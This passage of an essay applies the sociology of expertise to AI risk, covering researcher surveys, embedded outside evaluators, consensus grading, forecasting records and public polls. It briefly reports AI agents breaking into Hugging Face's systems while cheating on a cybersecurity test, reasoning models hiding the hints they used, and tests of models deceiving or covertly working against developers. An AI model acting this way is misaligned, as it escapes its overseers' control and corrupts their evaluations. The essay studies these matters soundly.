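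Field asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that intelligent systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. A third knew no more than the name of the alignment problem. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

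Respondents to Field's survey who knew AI safety concepts such as scalable oversight tended to worry more. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field sees two clusters of belief, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and suggests that scepticism about the risks may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

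This applies the deficit model to AI researchers instead of the public, and the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and found no clear difference in how their opinions changed. A few minutes' reading is a mild test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics just need information.

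People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. More than 40 per cent of respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest error on the training data, though many of them probably do this at work. And 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the name of the argument for that prediction.

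Field acknowledges that the sample was small, the response rate was low and people interested in safety were probably more likely to respond. The comparison between professions is even less reliable. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and the averages Field gives for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics gave it 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

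The survey supports the conclusion that a good publication record in machine learning doesn't guarantee that someone has studied the arguments about catastrophe. An official who wants an opinion on those arguments should therefore ask prospective advisers what they have read and worked on. Field also found that 77 per cent of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

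### What a Turing Award does not settle

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Field cites Hinton and Bengio among those who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and LeCun as putting the probability of existential catastrophe below 1 per cent. Even if the prize qualified its winners to judge this risk, deferring to them would not settle the question, because they disagree.

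All three have contributory expertise in what neural networks can learn and how training shapes them. This expertise is directly relevant to some steps in the argument, such as whether present methods could produce a system that makes long-term plans. It is much less relevant to whether a company would switch off a profitable system or whether a government would notice trouble in time. On those questions the three are using referred expertise, and Collins and his colleagues would expect them to have learned the language of the people who study such questions.

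Asking which step of the argument each laureate rejects is a better way to weigh the disagreement than counting laureates on each side. If LeCun says a particular design can't plan, he is speaking about his own field, and other researchers can test the claim. But if he says people would simply turn a dangerous machine off, a specialist in industrial accidents may have more to contribute. Other specialists may likewise have more to contribute when Hinton and Bengio move from what networks can learn to what governments will do.

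Long study of the dangers of AI does not make someone an authority on the overall risk either. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, as saying that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. He is right, but he has also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, and computer science has no method for arriving at such a figure.

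### Collins on machines that talk

Collins has himself claimed technical standing on AI. In his book *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that no computer would be fluent in a natural language, or pass a severe Turing test, without being fully part of human society, and that gradual progress with existing techniques would not get a computer to that point. He had spent decades studying how people learn skills and language from a community, which gave him grounds for an opinion, and he used this knowledge to predict what engineers would manage to build.

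The prediction about fluency has held up poorly, since language models trained mostly on text now converse easily on almost any subject. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins accepted that there had been "startling improvements in language handling" but argued that the models have no moral compass, because they produce fabrications as fluently as facts. He traced this to their lack of a human upbringing, which he said learning from the internet does not replace.

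This newer criticism has held up better. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The outside investigators had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the agents they used was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him and the investigators' admission that such agents have much worse judgement than human researchers.

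On the other hand, METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that the models can do a good deal of skilled work despite whatever they lack. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that humans remain in control of that work but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anyone who shares Collins's doubts about the models' judgement should therefore keep checking whether those doubts still apply to the latest models.

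*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes "overshadowing", in which a settled body of writing is so dominant that a model repeats the usual answer even after a small change to the question has made that answer nonsensical. Researchers can test for this by inventing such questions and counting each new model's failures. Collins and Thorne's broader conclusion, that the intelligence is in the humans and not in the models, is much harder to test. If a model stopped making these mistakes, someone could still say that it had borrowed the right answers from people.

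Language models also create a problem for Collins's theory of expertise, because a player can pass his imitation game regardless of how they became fluent. If a model convinced a demanding interrogator that it was an expert on gravitational waves, Collins would have to credit it with interactional expertise or concede that passing proves less than he thought. The Hugging Face investigation supports the second option, since the agents' fluent analysis was often wrong.

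### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" know

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed (Fortune, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune stresses that the tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary, so the signatories are not asking for a slowdown now.

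The text also makes the factual claims that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. A company's chief scientist is very well placed to know what the company believes. Many signatories could also see how much research their models were already doing, which outsiders could not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi, a newsletter writer, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of the evidence for a larger figure came from models that Anthropic had not released.

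The employees who signed probably knew before almost anyone else which way things were moving, but their inside knowledge did not make them good at measuring the effect. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

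Whether governments should be able to slow AI down depends on how people weigh delayed benefits against danger and how much power they want governments to have. A signatory's view on this counts as much as a nurse's. Whether the tools for slowing AI could work is a technical question, but mostly one for people who know how to monitor computer chips or verify treaties. Training a model doesn't teach someone how to inspect a foreign data centre. The number of signatures doesn't measure expert agreement either, because nobody counted the colleagues who read the statement and declined to sign.

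### When the core-set works for the company

Collins and Evans based their model of a core-set on physicists who argued with rivals at other institutions. Even when Britain's electricity board tested its own nuclear flask, outside engineers could see that the rails were missing. But nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, and most of the people who know the model best work for the company.

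Employees have complained about this for years. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees and said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, such fear would reduce what evaluators can learn.

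People often trust an employee more when she speaks against her employer's interest. That rule is hard to apply to AI companies, because a statement that AI is advancing dangerously fast may hurt the company by alarming regulators and help it by attracting investors. METR examined Anthropic's rate of progress while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and METR's finding could have either effect.

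Excluding company staff from the technical phase would exclude most of the knowledge. It is better to have reviewers who don't depend on the company check the staff's claims, which requires giving those reviewers enough access.

### What outside evaluators can see

An ordinary evaluation before release gives evaluators rather little access. For its summary of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model remotely, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total.

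METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also publicly disagreed with those companies. In May 2026, METR said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

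In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access" too. A month later, as CNA reports, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

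Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

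OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

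The fourth assessor, the nonprofit lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks its staff may study a handful of models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it can say which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce states that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

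By late November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, but OpenAI had not yet kept its own. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has agreed to plan a fuller assessment with Transluce in early 2027. But thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

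Restrictions on conversation may do the most to limit what outside evaluators can learn. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, says that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and said that employees "help you find your blind spots". Collins's sociologists learned physics by talking with physicists for years. An evaluator who has only documents and a list of approved contacts will find it harder to learn what the staff know but have never written down.

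Even when outside experts have very good access, the public can struggle to check their conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

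His second reason is serious because publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was measuring. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors. A public regulator with qualified staff could read the full report in confidence and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nobody seeing them, but that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. Without a public regulator, a legislator who wants to rely on METR's estimate has to trust the judgement of a few people who have seen the evidence, and METR itself considers that more trust than is ideal.

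## Judging how far experts can settle an AI question

A government may consult the right experts about a question nobody can answer, so Collins and Evans classify controversial sciences as well as experts. They distinguish four types by whether specialists can be expected to agree, which affects how much of a decision can rest on expert advice.

| Type of science | Will the specialists agree? | What experts contribute | What politics contributes |
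|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | They already do | The factual answer, as consultants | The choice of what to do about it |
| Golem | Not yet, but probably in time | Competing findings, and the work of resolving them | A larger share than in normal science, which shrinks as the specialists agree |
| Historical | Not in the foreseeable future | Estimates that are unlikely to become much more certain | A large and lasting share |
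| Reflexive historical | Not without social or cultural regulation | Estimates, including some from experts on politics and society | A large and lasting share, through choices that also change the outcome |

The golem is a creature of Jewish legend, strong but clumsy, and Collins had used it as an image of science in a series of books with Trevor Pinch. Two questions were examples of Golem science in 2002: whether a certain kind of genetically modified potato damaged rats' stomachs, and how strongly BSE was linked to the human brain disease CJD. Collins and Evans saw nothing to stop specialists from eventually agreeing on both, and no reason for anyone outside the laboratories and medical schools to influence the answers. In the meantime, ministers had to decide what to do about beef, and the specialists couldn't decide that for them, partly because they didn't yet know how strong the link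 to CJD was.

Historical sciences study a single course of events that nobody can rerun. Scientists can test in a laboratory what a modified crop does to one animal, but its effect on the countryside depends on a system too complicated to model accurately. Such a question is reflexive when people's behaviour is one of the causes. Future warming, for example, depends on emissions, which depend on political and ethical arguments that people haven't had yet. Collins and Evans would therefore include experts on policy and society in the technical phase, as well as holding the usual political debate.

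They used global warming as an example of both historical types and expected no agreement soon. That now looks too sweeping, because climate scientists have since agreed that human emissions are warming the planet, though the temperature in 2100 remains uncertain. It makes more sense to sort individual questions than whole sciences. Climate scientists also handle the reflexive part by estimating the warming that would follow from each of several emissions paths. They can estimate how much warming would occur if emissions halved by 2050 much better than they can predict warming without assuming a path.

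### Six questions about AI

*Can small, deliberate changes to a picture make an image-recognition system misidentify it?* This is a question of normal science, and the answer is yes. Researchers demonstrated the effect more than a decade ago, many laboratories have reproduced it, and no serious dispute remains. A hospital that wants to use such a system can ask a competent consultant about the effect.

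Whether language models help beginners do dangerous work in a biology laboratory is a question of Golem science. Specialists have disagreed about the answer, but they can test it by giving some beginners a model, withholding it from others and comparing how many in each group succeed.

Another question for Golem science is whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers reveals what produced the answer. It qualifies as Golem science because researchers can interfere with the process and see what changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That is good evidence about one model, but developers train the next one differently, so researchers have to test again. The agent that causes BSE stayed much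 the same while scientists argued about it, whereas an AI model may be obsolete before its specialists agree. The political share of a Golem question about AI may therefore never shrink in the way Collins and Evans expected.

*Why did American share prices plunge and largely recover within about half an hour on 6 May 2010?* Automated trading systems were reacting to each other and to human traders, and investigators have disagreed about how much each contributed. The question is historical because investigators have detailed records but cannot rerun the afternoon without one of the suspected causes. It isn't reflexive, since nothing anyone does now will change what happened.

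*Will AI put a large share of workers out of a job by 2040?* This question is reflexive historical, because employers, unions and governments will help to determine the answer, and some will act because of the forecasts. A government frightened by a prediction of mass unemployment might even prevent it by changing its policies.

*How likely is a catastrophe from loss of control of AI this century?* This question is also reflexive historical, since the answer depends on what companies build and governments allow. Parts of it are Golem questions, such as whether a particular monitoring system catches a model that has been trained to misbehave. Answering those would improve the overall estimate but couldn't settle it, because nobody knows what kind of system people will be monitoring in 2070.

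Collins and Evans treat widely used technologies, such as cars and personal computers, separately from the four types. Users help establish what such a technology is for and whether it succeeds, so their experience is part of the expertise. Computer companies already consult their most skilled customers as "lead users". Chatbots fit this category well. Someone who uses one every day to help care for a sick parent may know which of its instructions are useless in the middle of the night, so the developer has a technical reason to ask her.

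### What a laboratory trial settled

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet. Their paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describes how the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The main outcome was completing that work, which 5.2 per cent of the language-model group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group did, or about four people and five people.

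The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference, because few people in either group succeeded. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about nine percentage points worse with a model to about six points better. A six-point improvement would have nearly doubled the success rate.

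The results for individual tasks point to a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a lower chance of success and a large benefit. Quoting only the main outcome makes the models sound useless, while quoting only the cell-growing result makes them sound more helpful than the evidence allows.

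The trial also did not test the models of 2026, or what a trained biologist could do with any model. Further experiments could test both. But experiments alone cannot settle whether a possible 1.4-fold improvement justifies restricting a product that many students use, because that depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits. Before the trial, an official could fairly say that the specialists were only guessing about what beginners could do in the laboratory. The trial gave the specialists a measurement, but it started to go out of date with the next model release.

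### Real and counterfeit disputes

A company or a government that dislikes an answer may pretend that the specialists are still arguing. Martin Weinel, the Cardiff researcher who worked with Collins and Evans, proposed four criteria for recognising what he calls a counterfeit scientific controversy. As Caudill sets them out, a genuine one has to meet them all:

1. The disputed claim is continuous with science, so that scientists could in principle take it up.
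2. The people who challenge the consensus have relevant technical expertise.
3. The disagreement is still going on among the experts, and not only in front of outside audiences.
4. The challengers have done scientific work that supports their claim. Speculation doesn't count.

Weinel worked these out for the controversy Mbeki claimed to see in South Africa, particularly over AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby.

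Caudill also describes a simpler Australian case from Darrin Durant's work. In September 2016 a storm brought down power lines in South Australia and blacked out the state. Conservative politicians blamed wind power, although they had been advised that it was not the problem. By Weinel's third criterion there was no technical dispute, though anyone who followed the argument in the newspapers would have thought there was.

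The dispute over catastrophic risk from AI is harder to classify. It easily meets the criteria about expertise and continuing disagreement, since Turing Award winners are on both sides, but it is less clear that it meets the requirement for scientific work. Researchers have run experiments on deception and on evading instructions, although nobody has observed a machine take over a country. It is better to apply the criteria to each step of the argument. A claim that current models sometimes deceive people in tests has scientific work behind it, while a claim about the motives of a machine in 2070 has very little. Calling the whole controversy counterfeit because claims about catastrophe are speculative would be wrong, since the same standard would also reject confident claims that catastrophe is impossible.

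The criteria also cannot identify pretended agreement, only pretended disagreement. If researchers keep their doubts to themselves because they fear for their jobs, an outsider who applies the third criterion will find no dispute and may wrongly accuse the one person who speaks up of inventing one. Weinel concedes that identifying a manufactured controversy will sometimes be difficult or impossible. In a field where companies employ many of the experts, an investigator should at least find out who was free to speak.

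### Who would grade the agreement?

In *Why Democracies Need Science*, Collins and Evans (2017) would give this work to the Owls, the panel of scientists and social scientists described earlier. They speak of "grades of consensus" because the strength of an agreement is a fact about a group of people and can vary. The Owls would report the grade without recommending a policy. In *Populism and Science*, Collins and Evans (2019) add that ministers who gamble on contested evidence should admit there is an alternative view.

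Forensic evidence illustrates the grades. In *The Consensus Rule*, Evans (2022) discusses a proposal that American juries should defer to the consensus of the relevant experts, and suggests that a judge should first establish what that consensus is. The judge could tell the jury to treat DNA identification as reliable, leaving the lawyers to argue about whether a sample was contaminated. Ordinary fingerprints would get a lower grade, because fingerprint examiners consider their method reliable but a group of academics says that nobody has established this. The judge would have to describe both positions.

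Evans also explains why grading is difficult. Experts agree more readily on a modest claim than on a bold one, so the wording affects the grade. Nearly all AI researchers might accept that language models have produced deceptive answers in tests, but far fewer might accept that future models will deceive people to gain power. An official who asked about "AI deception" could report either result. Several disciplines may also each have their own consensus, and people with practical experience may reply that no discipline has all the relevant knowledge. Any grade for an AI question would therefore have to come with the exact sentence the Owls put to the experts and a list of the groups they asked.

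A reader argued in a letter in Times Higher Education that consensus "does not matter at all to science", since one scientist with a better hypothesis is right even if 999 disagree. Shields (2020), in *Do Democracies Need KnOWLedge?*, likewise observes that consensus doesn't guarantee truth. Both are correct, but a minister who hears from a thousand scientists cannot tell which dissenter has the better hypothesis. Most dissenters turn out to be wrong, so the minister does better to follow the majority until the dissenter has persuaded some colleagues. Shields also finds the Owls elitist, because only two occupations may join. This is a stronger objection for AI, where a security tester without a degree may notice something that all the academics have overlooked.

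The statistician Cosma Shalizi likes the idea of publishing a report from the Owls beside each report from a national academy of science, but in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through* he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate judging the state of a debate from judging the science. Collins and Evans think the two can be separated. In *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (2024), they and their colleague Caudill argue that deciding what is true in a field takes specialist knowledge, whereas deciding what its members agree on is a social judgement of a kind people make in many areas of life.

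Their reply to a critic makes the separation look less clean. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman complained that courts would end up polling experts and would have to accept a consensus even if it rested on suspect data. Caudill and colleagues answered that a finding of consensus must be open to challenge, for example because the data are suspect. But somebody then has to decide whether the data are suspect, which is a scientific judgement. For AI, the Owls would need members able to read a safety evaluation and notice if the testers had left something out.

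Shalizi's more awkward objection is that Collins and Evans spent their careers weakening the idea that science gives reliable information about the world. If social pressures determine what physicists believe, they presumably also determine what sociologists believe about physicists. Collins and colleagues say that social scientists are experts on the nature of consensus, not on the findings themselves. That describes what they study but doesn't show that they are good at it. The Owls could show this by recording their grades and checking them later. If the agreements they graded as strong nearly always held up ten years later, and the weak ones often didn't, a minister would have a reason to trust the grades without relying on anyone's theory of science.

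### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters already keep such records. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier competitions. After months of making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, the two groups still disagreed about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

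Nobody can score those figures yet, but the participants also predicted nearer events. When the institute checked these predictions in 2025, it found that both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that occurred, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. The largest surprise was in mathematics, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 per cent.

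The specialists understood AI progress better. That is a reason to discount forecasts that rely on slow progress, but little reason to think the specialists are also closer to the truth about extinction. Although faster progress leaves less time to prepare, predicting a mathematics score is a different skill from predicting whether people would lose control of a machine and fail to regain it. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

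The institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that does better than 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

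People often quote such dates without the condition. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, and a median date of 2050 if it comes, the forecast implies only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The two groups also disagreed much less about the date of AGI than the 2022 groups had about extinction. People may roughly agree on when a powerful system will exist and still disagree about what would happen next.

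In another 2026 report, the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described machines taking over most AI research during 2027, although its authors' best guesses were somewhat later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used METR's disputed measurements to estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In 2025, METR had estimated about seven months.

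This difference matters a great deal after a few years. Suppose a model can do a task that takes a person an eight-hour day. If the task length doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, and a model in 2028 could do about three months of work. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold, to a little over two weeks of work. Both forecasters could be reading the same measurements correctly so far. They disagree over whether the recent, faster pace will last, which depends on money, chips, electricity and government policy as well as computer science.

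### Are the probabilities of catastrophe good enough to use?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) examine how someone could estimate the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but no past events resemble the arrival of superhuman machines closely enough to support a similar estimate. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that expressing it as a percentage makes it look more precise than it is.

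A good record on ordinary questions doesn't solve this, because it is weak evidence of a person's skill with very unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a one in a thousand chance of happening. If the true chance of each is one in a hundred, the forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but there is still a 37 per cent chance that none of the disasters will happen and the forecaster's record will look perfect.

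Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a risk estimate that reasonable people can dismiss as a guess isn't one. Collins and Evans could accept this and still defend the authority of experts, since they never thought a technical estimate was enough to decide a policy.

Forecasters answer that a government that refuses to use numbers still relies on a guess, but one that nobody can inspect. Philip Tetlock, who helped run the 2022 tournament, and Dan Gardner give an example in *Superforecasting* (2015). In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from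 20 to 80 per cent.

Forecasting has exposed the disagreement over AI but has been less successful at resolving it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them argue for weeks. The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. Neither group's forecasts changed much. The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together, but found none that they expected to close much of the gap.

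Serious people's estimates differ by a factor of about two hundred, which is too large to average away. But a policy-maker can still ask whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose two panels put the chance of some AI disaster at 0.4 per cent and 3 per cent, the damage would be a trillion dollars, and a safeguard would halve the chance. On average the safeguard saves two billion dollars by the lower estimate and fifteen billion by the higher one. If it costs one billion, the government should buy it whichever panel is right. If it costs ten billion, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and nobody can check that. Narayanan and Kapoor are most persuasive about measures whose value depends on the disputed estimate in this way. The calculation also treats a dollar lost in a disaster like any other dollar. Many people would reject that assumption, and the public should decide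 whether to accept it.

Collins and Evans argue in their 2017 book that governments should keep consulting the economists who forecast growth and inflation, despite their poor record. Shalizi replies that if nobody can predict the economy reliably, governments might design policies that don't need predictions. For AI, such policies could include requiring developers to report serious accidents and keeping hospitals able to work when their software fails. Both would be useful whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, but they may not be enough if it is 20 per cent, so people would still need to argue about the number.

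### Does expert failure favour lay judgement?

The experts' errors strengthen the case for letting everyone judge only if other people judged better. The Cumbrian farmers qualified as experts because of what they knew about sheep, not because the scientists had made mistakes. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey, members of the public generally expected slower AI progress than the experts did, and the experts' 2022 forecasts had already underestimated its pace. The public's forecasts would probably have been even less accurate.

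The record supports wider error bars and less deference to any one group's estimate. It also supports giving politics a larger share in the decision, since citizens help determine the outcome that forecasters are trying to predict.

Uncertainty about forecasts does not justify waiting until the evidence is in. In *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, Evans (2021) studied the scientists who advised the British government on Covid-19 and concluded that early action had been impossible because the data thought necessary for it could not have arrived in time. He wanted advisory bodies to give expert judgement a larger role. An AI adviser could similarly say that she has no measurement, that her best guess of the risk is one in fifty, and that a colleague she respects thinks it is one in a thousand. A minister can act on that advice, and voters can see afterwards whose judgement the minister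 followed.

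## Gathering public views on AI, and what they can decide

If citizens are to say what experts should examine and how much risk is acceptable, someone has to find out what citizens think. Some methods only let people pick from a list of answers, while others let them object to the question. The table lists the methods by how much control participants have over the question, from least to most.

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | Who writes the agenda | What follows |
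|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A random sample | Almost nothing beyond the questions | The pollster | Publication, and nobody has to act |
| Company consultation | People the company recruits | Examples the company has picked | The company | The company decides what to change |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often with a control group for comparison | Briefing papers and experts' answers | The organisers and sponsors | A second poll, which the sponsors may use |
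| Citizens' assembly | People drawn by lot to resemble the population | Evidence from witnesses over several days | An official body sets the topic, and members write the recommendations | The official body accepts or rejects them |
| Protest or refusal | Anyone who wants to | Whatever they find out for themselves | The participants | Whatever their pressure achieves |

### Opinion polls

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. In 2024 it surveyed 5,410 members of the public and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found by listing the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the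 United States over the next 20 years, against 17 per cent of the public. The two groups were much closer on control, with 57 per cent of the experts and 55 per cent of the public wanting more control over AI in their own lives. Most people in both groups also worried more about too little regulation than about too much.

Seventy-six per cent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24 per cent of the public, so the deficit model, which attributes the gap in optimism to public ignorance, may not fully explain it. The experts also disagreed among themselves. Sixty-three per cent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36 per cent of the women did, although all of them worked on AI or related topics.

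Familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people enthusiastic about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. Yet 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. This is weak evidence about how knowledge affects attitudes, because using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works, but it should discourage companies that expect trying their products to ease people's worries.

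Pew sometimes asks respondents about facts they can't know. In the 2024 surveys, 64 per cent of the public and 39 per cent of the experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Collins and Evans would object to treating either figure as a finding about jobs. The public has no special knowledge of the matter, and someone who has presented a paper on machine learning may know nothing about labour markets. By June 2026 the public's figure had risen to 71 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. A government may need to know that more people are worried, but that doesn't help it decide how many workers to retrain.

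Polls are better suited to other questions. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly. This is largely a judgement about what people want, so the respondents were entitled to make it. Wynne and Jasanoff would point out that respondents could say little else. A person tired of fake videos and a person who fears human extinction would both have ticked "too quickly", and a minister who read the result could not tell them apart or learn who they thought should set the pace.

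Pew cannot make anyone act on its results. In the same survey, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024.

### Consultations that companies run

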